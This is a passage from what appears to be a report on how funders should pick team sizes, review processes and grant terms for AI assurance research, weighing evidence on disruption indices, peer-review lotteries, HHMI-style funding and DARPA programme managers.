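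The deletions themselves might explain the result. Reversing the worked example shows that deleting references can raise a paper's score from 0.04 to 0.20 with no change in the research, and only the larger teams' papers had references deleted. A solo author who cites 15 works has presumably listed the 15 that mattered most, but a team's list of 30, cut at random to 15, has an even chance of losing its main source. That loss is serious because Lin and colleagues, in their work on displacement, found that a typical paper's most-cited reference receives about 40% of all citations to its references. Huang and Xie describe the exercise as a diagnostic and acknowledge that deletion also changes which references remain.

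Their explanation also requires larger teams to cite more, but within a single decade larger teams often don't cite more on average. In the 1980s, solo papers in their data averaged 24.7 references, papers with four authors averaged 20.1, and papers with ten or more averaged 22.3. In the 2010s, solo and five-author papers both averaged about 35, and papers from the largest teams averaged 43. These figures don't refute the explanation, because many solo papers could still have very short reference lists, where D is most sensitive. But they make it doubtful that list length explains the whole difference between, say, one author and five.

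A different test gives stronger evidence that D is biased. Huang and Xie scrambled the citation network, changing who cited whom while keeping each paper's numbers of references and citations almost the same. A scrambled network contains no real disruption, yet D still fell as reference lists got longer, by about 85% as much as in the real network. Most of the fall must therefore come from how D is calculated.

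### One reference at a time

Huang and Xie proposed a replacement, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It applies the formula for D to one reference at a time, as if that were the only work the paper cited, and averages the results, so a longer reference list no longer lowers the score automatically. On this index, disruption rises with team size, from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and the pattern appears in all four broad fields they examined.

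They tested 1D on 1,469 papers that experts had singled out, such as Nobel and Turing Award papers. They measured how often an index ranked a celebrated paper above an ordinary one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. 1D did so 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the award, and D did so between 26% and 79% of the time.

That looks decisive until one asks what 1D rewards. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, answered within the month that it gives obscure references as much weight as famous ones. Suppose that N later papers cite a study, and that C papers cite one of its references. The score for that reference can't be lower than

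1 − 2C/N

If 1,000 papers cite the study and 100 cite the reference, the score is at least 0.8, even if all 100 also cite the study. The score cannot be negative if the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the study.

This can reverse a verdict. Suppose a paper with 80 citations develops one famous earlier study. Of the 80 citing papers, 60 also cite the famous study, and another 400 papers cite the study but not the paper. The score for that reference is (20 − 60)/480, or about −0.08. The paper also cites nine minor works, each with ten later citations, two of which come from the 80 papers. Each minor work scores (78 − 2)/88, or about 0.86. The average across all ten references is 0.77, so 1D would rate the paper as highly disruptive even though it mostly extends a famous study.

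The condensate paper is a real example. It scores −0.59 against the experiment it extended, which has more than 5,000 citations, and +0.89 against a little-cited paper on a magnetic trap. Lin, Yang and Wu calculate a D of −0.55 and a 1D of +0.61 for the paper as a whole. Of the 511 Nobel-winning papers they also examined, 107 had a negative D, and 106 of those had a positive 1D.

Lin and colleagues also showed that the size of D, ignoring its sign, ranks Nobel papers above ordinary ones 89% of the time, compared with 78% when the sign is included. In the same test, 1D did so 97% of the time. Part of 1D's success therefore comes from blurring the distinction between disruptive and developing work, which the index was supposed to measure. 1D may also succeed because prize-winning papers usually have far more citations than most of the works they cite, which gives them high scores almost automatically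 under its formula. Larger teams also attract more citations, so 1D may rise with team size for the same reason. Comparing teams whose papers have equal numbers of citations would help settle this. Huang and Xie also defined a version of 1D that weights each reference by its citations, which would partly meet this objection, but they reported results only for the unweighted version.

Lin, Yang and Wu's evidence on team size is narrower than their title suggests. From 9.4 million articles, they compared papers with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Teams, especially those of ten or more, were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the lowest twentieth on D. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing science, but it does not show that small teams disrupt it. That would require the same comparison for the highest twentieth. A paper with few citations rarely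 scores far from zero in either direction, because N_R is much larger than the other counts. Large teams' papers are cited more, so large teams could be more common at both ends.

They also report that D shows no consistent trend with reference-list length once team size is fixed. This seems inconsistent with the scrambled networks and the PNAS comparison. The results may differ because the analyses cover different ranges of papers, since Huang and Xie found that D falls steeply up to about 30 references and then flattens out.

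Huang and Xie make a good case that D is biased, especially for papers with short reference lists. Their results do not show that large teams are more disruptive, because deleting references favours large teams and 1D favours heavily cited papers. Lin, Yang and Wu expose a serious flaw in 1D and show that large teams write more strongly developmental papers, but they do not re-establish the large advantage for small teams reported in 2019. Leibel and Bornmann's estimate, which is close to zero, remains the most credible.

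It is also unclear whether a better index would settle the matter. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) reports that D gives conflicting scores to teams that make the same discovery at the same time. Under D's formula, if the second team to publish cites the first, every later paper that cites both lowers the second team's score but not the first team's. This problem can arise in assurance research too, where two teams published sparse autoencoders a month apart in 2023.

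### Would a funder get the same result by choosing the team size?

No study in this dispute shows what happens when a funder decides team size. Researchers normally choose their collaborators after they have an idea. Someone with an odd idea may work alone because nobody else believes in it, while a promising extension of a popular method easily attracts ten people. Small teams would then write more disruptive papers even if size had no effect. Comparing papers by the same author doesn't remove this problem, since one person can have both odd and popular ideas. A funder that split a group of ten into five pairs would fund the same people and probably much the same ideas.

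The number of authors is also a poor guide to what a grant pays for. Two people may write a paper in a laboratory of thirty, using equipment and code that the others built. All these studies compare papers, but funders pay for people and equipment. If a pair and a group of ten are equally likely to write a disruptive paper, and the pair costs a fifth as much, the pair is the better investment. The actual difference in cost depends on the work, and citation databases don't record budgets.

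Experiments could answer the causal question, but the existing ones use tasks unlike research. Barboni, Bohsali and Giannone (2026), in *Scaling Up, Splitting Apart*, randomly assigned 1,582 women in rural India to production teams of 5, 8 or 12. Output per person fell as teams grew, and communication broke up into subgroups. Large research groups may well have the same problem, though making goods to a known pattern is very different from looking for an unknown result. Watts, Mao and Suri, in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, ran an online experiment with 47 teams. They noted that neither theory nor earlier evidence consistently favoured large or small teams on complex tasks. *Too Big to Innovate?*, a registered experiment, assigns students to groups of four, six or eight to solve puzzles. Solving puzzles is closer to innovation, but still very different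 from working on a three-year research grant.

A team's composition may matter as much as its size. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) finds that structurally diverse teams score higher on D, and that the link is stronger in larger teams. This is another correlation based on the same disputed index, but it suggests that a funder with good reason to support a large team could try to offset some of the disadvantages of size by choosing a structurally diverse one.

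### Team size in assurance research

This evidence includes little computer science. Wu and colleagues named it and engineering as the only consistent exceptions to their pattern. But their database covered only journal articles, and researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences, so the exceptions may reflect the data more than the fields. Leibel and Bornmann's sample was 81% biology and medicine and 1% engineering. Liang and colleagues found that AI author teams grew between 2005 and 2020 in universities, companies and mixed groups, but that doesn't show whether the larger teams did better work.

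The ten-year wait is also a practical obstacle. If it takes a decade of citations to see which small teams changed their field, a funder of assurance research will have to choose its next several rounds of grants without that information. By then, the models that the first grantees studied will be long out of use.

In assurance research, the task is therefore a better guide to team size than any average across science. Three people were enough for the proof behind randomised smoothing. Two people can often do similar work, such as proving a theorem, reanalysing somebody else's data, or arguing that a popular test doesn't measure what its designers think, and adding eight more would mostly increase the time spent on coordination.

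Two people could not have carried out METR's time-horizon study on any reasonable schedule, because it included thousands of hours of timed human work. Tests of dangerous capabilities also need engineers who can build secure environments and watch the agents inside them. A funder that capped every team at three people would exclude this work, and one that required large consortia would push the theorists to recruit partners they didn't need.

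The same line of research can need a small team at one stage and a large one at another. Five people could test sparse autoencoders on small open models, but applying them to a commercial model took a company with engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the model's internals. A funder that judged the small team by whether it could also do the later work would have turned down a useful early test of the method.

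AI is also changing how much a small team can do. The main studies of team size and disruption cover papers from before 2020, when people wrote nearly all the code for their experiments. Claude has since written software proofs of a kind that used to take experts years. Two researchers with capable AI agents may now manage projects that once needed a group of engineers, if someone pays for the computing. A funder that wants to support small teams should therefore base the computing budget on what each experiment needs, even if that is several times the cost of salaries.

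## Does peer review turn away novel proposals?

Public funders mostly choose projects by peer review. Researchers who know the field score the proposals, and the funder usually supports the highest-ranked ones until the money runs out. Critics have long complained that reviewers prefer safe extensions of familiar work, which would be a serious problem for a funder that wants breakthroughs. The complaint is hard to test because nobody finds out how a rejected proposal would have turned out.

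Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided part of this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. They ran a real competition at a US medical school for research ideas on hormone-related disease, which attracted 150 short, single-author proposals. They asked 142 of the school's researchers to score 15 proposals each, from 1 to 10, for likely impact. The reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or what anyone else thought of it.

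A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers, about 12 terms on average. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in an earlier paper in PubMed, a huge database of medical research. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs.

After adjusting for topic, format and the author's record, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Nearly all of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher.

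This result is weaker than the randomised design makes it look. The study randomised who read each proposal, but not how novel the proposals were. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03, so the penalty appears only after the adjustments. The adjusted analysis covers 689 scores, or about 49 proposals at 14 reviewers each. With so few proposals and so many adjustments, the size of the penalty could depend heavily on which ones were chosen. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel proposals may actually be worse on average.

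The randomisation gives much better evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose own papers were closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than reviewers whose papers were furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of self-interest, such as especially harsh scores for novel proposals close to the reviewer's own work, and found none. They think experts give lower scores because they notice more flaws.

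### Do good scores predict good research?

Reviewers could undervalue novelty and still be useful judges. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants scored by the same committee in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Grants with scores about ten percentile points worse had 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers had therefore noticed something about the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

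Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

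These findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' own analysis, each percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap went with about 96 fewer, and the median grant had about 128. Some of that difference may come from later grants having both better scores and more citations per paper. But citations vary so much from grant to grant that a big average difference explains very little of the variation. Scores like these can therefore help an agency that makes thousands of awards a lot, but they are nearly useless to a funder choosing between two good proposals.

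Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show whether committees reject the best unconventional ideas. They also count citations, which novel work collects slowly. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked for papers whose reference lists combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. According to their summary on Social Science Space, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of reaching the most-cited 1% in their field, and a wider spread of results. Moderately novel papers showed an advantage only after at least nine years, they wrote in LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016). Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013, which gave their latest grants about five years. A committee that marked down work that was slow to collect citations could therefore look more accurate in such data than it was.

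### When reviewers disagree

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals, and the funder can afford one.

| Proposal | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 |
| B | 10, 10, 9, 3, 2 | 6.8 |

A wins, although three of the five reviewers thought B was much better. Whether this is a mistake depends on how steeply the value of research rises with its quality. If each extra point doubles the value, A is worth 2⁷ = 128 units and B is worth (1,024 + 1,024 + 512 + 8 + 4)/5, or about 514, four times as much.

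That sum assumes all five opinions are equally likely to be right. If the 2 and the 3 came from the only reviewers who understood the method, and they found a fatal flaw, B is worth at most 8 units. This is a real possibility, because reviewers in the medical school trial gave harsher scores to proposals close to their own expertise.

A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the others think. If one in five qualified people would love a proposal, a panel of five has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of including at least one of them. A bad proposal that one in five people would overrate has the same chance of finding a supporter. Golden tickets work best if novel proposals divide reviewers, but Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for the most novel fifth of proposals. Reviewers in that study seem to have marked novel proposals down fairly uniformly, in which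 case many would have had no reviewer willing to use a golden ticket on them.

There is much less trial evidence on golden tickets than on the other alternatives. *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) lists experiments by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) and its partner funders on lotteries, distributed review and desk rejection, but none on golden tickets. A DARPA programme manager can also back an idea alone but, unlike a reviewer with a golden ticket, remains responsible for the project afterwards.

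Adding reviewers is the more conventional remedy for disagreement. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience* (2025) reports that agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This is close to what a standard formula predicts. If a single reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.18, the formula gives 0.40 for three reviewers and 0.66 for nine. Reaching 0.9 would take about 40 reviewers, which no funder could find for every proposal. Adding reviewers also makes the average score more repeatable without removing a bias they share, so if most people in a field undervalue unfamiliar ideas, nine reviewers will undervalue them more consistently than three.

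### Drawing lots

Fang and colleagues concluded that NIH might as well identify the best fifth of proposals, then choose among them at random or by the agency's own priorities. Several funders have since tried partial lotteries. The Volkswagen Foundation's trial provides the most information about the research that followed.

The foundation's "Experiment!" scheme offered up to €120,000 for risky ideas in science and engineering. Knoke explains in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that, from 2017, staff cut each round's applications to a shortlist of 80 to 120. A jury chose the best 15 to 20. The foundation then put every eligible proposal, including the jury's choices, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again. In both groups, 60% of projects led to publications, and the number of patent applications did not differ.

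This doesn't prove the foundation's claim that the lottery didn't lower quality. The scheme funded only 183 projects, some of them before the lottery began. Even if all 183 had been split evenly between jury and lottery selection, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 14 percentage points. Publishing something is also a very low standard for a scheme meant to find breakthroughs. The lottery may have had more effect by changing what people proposed. In a survey, 84% of the grantees who responded said that the lottery encourages applications for risky research, though they had reason to like it because they had all won grants.

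The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, went further in 2022. Its assessors now check only whether an application for a small research grant is good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. According to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 in the latest round. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. But their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so nearly all of the change came from who applied, not from how the academy chose. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what research came out of it.

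A partial lottery can help a novel proposal only if reviewers let it into the draw. NERC, the UK's environmental research council, had a similar problem with proposals from under-represented groups. Its scheme funded the top proposals automatically and drew lots in the band below. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) compares four rounds with earlier schemes. The gap in success rates between white applicants and those of other ethnicities fell from about 16 percentage points to about 9, but the change could have been due to chance. UKRI (2025) notes in a summary that even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have closed the gap, because panels had already scored too many proposals from under-represented groups as uncompetitive. A proposal that loses two points for being unfamiliar would miss the draw in the same way. At the Volkswagen Foundation, more than 5,000 people applied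 over eight rounds, so staff must have removed most applications before the jury review or the lottery.

One way round this is to draw lots first and review only the winners. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a large German funder that did this and estimated that the whole process cost 68% less than a conventional one. The number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. Unusual proposals are as likely to be drawn as any others, but they still have to pass review, and a brilliant proposal can be eliminated before anyone has read it. According to Knoke, the Swiss National Science Foundation also uses partial lotteries in some schemes.

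The UK Metascience Unit ran simulations and trials and judged the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. Coe, in *Metascience comes of age*, also objects in principle, asking why a difference of one mark, or ten, should count if 0.2 marks is too small to count. The Metascience Unit's reliability figure suggests an answer. If three-reviewer averages have a reliability of 0.4 and a standard deviation of one point, and scores follow a normal distribution, a very large panel would also prefer a proposal that leads by 0.2 points about 55% of the time, and one that leads by two points about 88% of the time. A lottery therefore loses almost no information among proposals near the cutoff, but a lot among those further away. This is a good reason to use lotteries for close calls, but mainly to save the panel's time, as they do little to favour novel proposals.

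### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed peer review, everyone who applies to a scheme also scores some of the other applications. In the Metascience Unit's trial, this cut about three months from the process, making it 53% to 65% faster than a typical UKRI call. However, Coe reports that 66% of surveyed applicants strongly disagreed that it would give their application appropriate reviewers.

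The Volkswagen Foundation tested this more directly in 2024, in a humanities scheme called "Open Up". *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes how the foundation put about 140 proposals through both an ordinary panel and distributed review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals, and promised to fund winners from both. Each proposal got at least three times as much reading time as usual, while each reviewer spent about 60% less time, according to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*. Applicants applied the criteria as consistently as experienced panel members. Eight of the ten proposals they chose also reached the panel's final stage.

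That overlap eases the worry that applicants will sabotage their rivals or can't judge quality, but it is discouraging for funders who want to find proposals that a panel would miss. Distributed review seems to reach fairly similar decisions to a panel's, but faster.

UKRI is now expanding its use. From October 2026, UKRI is also testing whether staff can reject weak applications without outside review, and running a retrospective trial of AI-assisted assessment that compares what a model would have concluded about past applications with what the reviewers decided. A model could do very well on this test by copying any prejudice the reviewers had against novelty. Comparing the model's judgements with how the funded research turned out would be more informative, though this would still leave out the rejected proposals.

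### Few reviewers, many ties

None of these trials involved assurance research. The closest is probably UKRI (2025), which used distributed review for early-career fellowships on how AI is changing science. Any novelty penalty may well be larger or smaller in assurance, because the field has fewer settled methods for reviewers to defend than medicine does. Finding reviewers is likely to be harder. On a narrow topic such as sparse autoencoders, the people best able to judge a proposal may have written papers with the applicant, be applying to the same call, or work for a company whose models the project would test.

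Excluding reviewers with ties would reduce favouritism but also lose some expertise. In a separate NIH study that Boudreau and colleagues discuss, Li found that committees favoured proposals that cited their members' work. But their decisions on those proposals also matched later research quality more closely, presumably because the members knew the area better.

Hiding applicants' names is probably not enough to protect novel proposals. The estimated novelty penalty appeared even though the medical school reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading. In assurance, a reviewer could also often guess the team from the model it had access to or the code it planned to extend.

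A funder could ask different reviewers different questions. People close to the work, including company staff, are well placed to say whether an experiment is feasible and whether someone has already tried it. They can write down specific objections for the applicant to answer. Reviewers with no stake in the topic can then judge whether the result would be worth having. This would also stop a single low score from getting a proposal rejected unless the reviewer gives a reason that others can check.

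Software can help find suitable reviewers. In a trial at the Metascience 2025 conference, Stafford and a colleague used a language model to match 441 submissions to 25 reviewers, and its match scores predicted how suitable the reviewers felt they were. Stafford said only that "maybe" this improves on human matching. If a topic has only a handful of experts, better matching would soon reach the same few people.

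Distributed review avoids the shortage of reviewers, because a call that attracts 100 assurance applicants also attracts 100 potential reviewers. It makes rivalry worse, since every reviewer gains if the others' proposals do badly. But the three months it saves matter more in assurance than in the humanities, because AI models change so quickly. Lotteries also suit assurance for close decisions, though a funder still has to check each proposal for methods that could make AI more dangerous.

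## Do longer and freer grants lead to bolder research?

Even after winning a grant for a novel proposal, a researcher who needs results within three years to win the next one has good reason to drop the risky part and finish the part that is sure to produce papers. Some funders try to prevent this by giving longer grants, letting researchers change topic, or funding people instead of projects. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American non-profit that funds biomedical scientists, extended its grants from five to seven years because it expected stable support to encourage risk-taking.

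### Why researchers play safe

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models the choice between a familiar method, whose chance of success is known, and a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would suggest that it is better than the familiar one. After a failure, the researcher can switch back.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has an even chance of being sound, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise it never works. Over two periods, a researcher who sticks to the familiar method can expect 1.00 successes. One who starts with the new method, and keeps it only if it works, can expect

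0.4 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.02

so the new method is just worth trying. If the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period, the totals fall to 0.75 for the familiar method and 0.72 for the new one, and the same researcher now does better by playing safe. A longer grant has the opposite effect. With three periods and no early cut-off, the new method's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.14, because the researcher has more time to use what the first attempt revealed.

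Manso's full model also allows for laziness. The best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for late success. Under this contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance and give quick feedback. The threat of ending the contract can help or hurt, since it discourages both laziness and exploration.

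In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in laboratory experiments with 379 people, who ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling in the business district and gave a recipe that worked well there. The school was the most profitable location, but it needed a very different recipe. Ederer and Manso randomly assigned people to different payment schemes and recorded how many were selling at the school by the end.

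| Payment | Share at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |

People on a fixed wage could experiment without losing pay, yet they did worse than people who earned a share of the later profits. They were also less systematic, as 55% kept careful records, compared with 82% of those with a profit share. This suggests that freedom works better if a serious review comes at the end. The threat of early termination removed most of the benefit, even though anyone could have met the profit target by following the old manager's advice.

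The experiment's design favoured exploration, because a better location existed and refining the old recipe gained little. If the business district had been the best place to sell, the same contract would have paid people to look for a better location that didn't exist. Researchers don't know in advance which situation they are in, and they lose years to a bad choice instead of part of an hour. A larger repeat in China and the United States, registered as *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025), was still under way in March 2026.

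### The Howard Hughes comparison

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third anyway, and it won him a share of the 2007 Nobel Prize. He later wrote that the NIH would have stopped funding him if the project had failed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and ask whether better grant terms would lead more scientists to take such risks.

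They compared NIH grants with Howard Hughes appointments, which follow Manso's recipe quite closely. A typical NIH grant supported a specified project for three to five years. Howard Hughes funded people rather than projects, usually for five years at first, and let them change direction. It judged renewals on a scientist's five best papers and a short proposal. Scientists it dropped got two more years of funding while they looked for other support. Achievements didn't significantly affect a scientist's chance of renewal at the first review, but they did at the second.

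Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended largely on NIH funding. They estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from gender, career age, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and record of highly cited papers. They removed 49 people who had no good match, including four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong to match. They then weighted the prize winners to resemble the appointees and compared how much each group's output changed.

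Howard Hughes appointment was associated with 39% more papers and 97% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The groups performed similarly for about three years and diverged only after four or five. Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than any they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as evidence of bolder work, because merely selecting star scientists should not have led to more failures.

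The flops are weaker evidence of boldness than they seem, because a scientist who publishes 39% more papers of the same kind will also publish about 39% more flops. The estimates for papers and flops come from different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a larger share of the papers failed. The change in subject matter is better evidence. Howard Hughes scientists worked on newer topics, and the overlap between their topics before and after appointment was about 10% lower than in the comparison group.

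Prestige could explain part of the citation result. Bob Grant reports in *The HHMI Bump* that papers published just before their authors' appointment got 12% more citations than expected, which neither the money nor the freedom can have caused. A small citation bonus can have a larger effect on the number of highly cited papers. If the share of papers with at least *c* citations is proportional to 1/*c*², then 12% more citations would push 25% more papers past any high threshold. Together with 39% more papers of unchanged quality, that would mean 74% more papers in the top 1%, so boldness could account for much less of the 97% increase. Azoulay and colleagues think the prestige effect is very modest, and later papers may not get the same bonus.

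Selection is harder to rule out. The appointees were already publishing more in the years just before they joined, and the jury, which read their plans as well as their records, may have picked people who were about to do something new anyway. Howard Hughes scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is "perhaps too good to be true" and the model is unlikely to work beyond a small elite. The comparison makes it likely that long-term support with more freedom helps outstanding scientists do more unusual work, but it gives a poor estimate of how much it helps them or what the same money would do for ordinary applicants.

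### Open topics at the US Air Force

The evidence on freedom to choose a topic is cleaner. The US Air Force gives research awards to small firms through competitions. In the conventional ones, it specifies the technology it wants, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and every proposal above a cutoff won.

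*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) used that cutoff to compare winners with losers, giving the most weight to firms near it. This regression-discontinuity design removes most of the head start that confounds the Howard Hughes comparison. The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award before.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later winning a military contract outside the scheme by 11.4 percentage points, of raising venture capital by 12 points and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. The contract figure has a wide margin of error. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. They may have made firms more likely to win another award from the same scheme, but the evidence is weak.

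Open competitions attracted younger firms, so Howell and colleagues checked whether the difference in applicants explained the result. Two findings suggest that the freedom itself made a difference. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional scheme, firms that won awards on more loosely worded topics later patented more than firms that won on narrow ones.

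The open awards were also smaller and shorter, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. So letting applicants choose the topic can be valuable even when the grant is short. But these firms were often adapting products they already sold to private customers, or planned to. An open award let them show the product to a buyer that hadn't known about it, and helped them convince investors that the buyer was interested. Such work is useful to a funder, but it is very different from spending years on an idea that may fail.

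### How much does length matter by itself?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute changed the length, freedom, size and prestige of support all at once. Myers and Tham separated length from size by asking 4,175 American professors to imagine a grant they could spend on any research. They randomly set the grant's value between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professors then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

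Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed but, on average, no more willing to take risks. Tenured professors did become more willing, perhaps because failure would hurt them less. Larger grants led professors to expand existing projects, and there was weaker evidence that they also made professors less likely to pursue new directions. Changing a grant's length or size by a realistic 15% to 30% produced effects of only one or two percentage points. Neither length nor size affected how many professors chose to make their work more accurate or reliable, the least popular option, which 17% chose.

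In a second exercise, the professors said they would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, on grants that averaged about $780,000. Many presumably expected to find more money when the grant ran out.

Only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham emailed took part in their survey, and people may predict their own behaviour badly. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that adding a year to an ordinary grant will change much. Myers and Tham think grant terms matter more by changing who applies than by changing how the winners behave.

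### Long and short support in assurance

Most assurance researchers work in a field that moves faster than biology. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured, it would grow about 380-fold in five years. A five-year project designed around agents that can do tasks that take a person an hour would end when agents could do tasks that take a person more than nine weeks of full-time work.

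This is a stronger argument against five-year plans than against five-year support. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives scientists several years of funding without holding them to a plan, so they can abandon a question when it stops mattering. Owain Evans's group used similar freedom to discover emergent misalignment. ARIA, by contrast, had to redirect its Safeguarded AI programme in 2025. The worst arrangement for a fast-moving field is a long grant with fixed deliverables, because researchers may spend the last years of the grant finishing work that is no longer useful.

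The case for long grants is strongest for mathematical theory. A researcher trying to define what "safe" means for an AI system may spend two years on definitions that fail. Proofs also remain valid when a new model comes out, as long as their assumptions still hold. Shared tools for formal verification need years of maintenance as well. But theorists also need the freedom to change plans, now that Claude can write software proofs.

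Short grants suit work that can produce an answer quickly, such as testing one model, reanalysing a benchmark, repeating a surprising experiment or checking whether a new monitoring method works at all. A three-month grant is little use if the funder takes six months to award it. The teams that test frontier models need funding that lasts longer than any single test. An evaluator that gets less than a week with a new model must already have its engineers, secure computers and test tasks in place. A funder could support such an organisation for several years and let it decide what to test.

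Open topics make most sense when applicants know about methods the funder doesn't. If a government has to find out whether a particular model can help with a particular kind of attack, it should ask for that test. The Air Force study measured contracts, investment and patents, and a good safety test may lead to none of them, so the study isn't evidence against asking for a specific test.

Many assurance researchers work independently or at small non-profits, so the survey of professors can't show how they would respond to a longer grant. An untenured professor faces a tenure decision whatever the grant's length, but an independent researcher's salary may stop when the grant does. A long grant, or a year of pay after a failed project, could give that researcher the job security that tenure gives a professor.

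Funders that tolerate failure also need a way to distinguish researchers who tried something ambitious and failed from those who did little. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) recommends releasing money in stages, which limits the loss, but researchers can then lose the grant at every stage. Funders could use an early review to assess what the researcher tried and learned, and judge success in a later one. But if the benefits take four or five years to appear, as they did at Howard Hughes, a funder that expects dangerous AI systems within three years has little reason to wait for them.

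## How does the DARPA programme manager model work, and how good is the evidence for it?

DARPA gives most of the freedom to its programme managers, whereas the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives it to the scientists it funds. Each DARPA manager chooses a problem, picks teams to work on it and can change what they do along the way. The US government founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that roughly 100 managers oversaw about $3 billion a year. Historians give DARPA some of the credit for the internet, the personal computer and the laser. Other American agencies have copied its methods, and most of the statistical evidence on the model comes from one of them, the energy agency ARPA-E.

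### From the job interview to the prototype

A manager's first contract lasts two years, and most managers stay for three to five. Ranka (2019), in *DARPA*, recalls starting three weeks after an interview with the agency's director, with a research background and very little management experience. Once hired, managers still need approval for a programme, and getting it can take anywhere from weeks to years. Joshua Elliott, a manager from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a programme at the interview but nine times out of ten end up running a modified version or something else. Jackel (2019), in *Program Management at DARPA*, began by taking over two robotics programmes that were about to end. Jackel knew machine learning but not robotics, spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, and then proposed three new programmes,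 largely to address the robots' limitations with machine learning.

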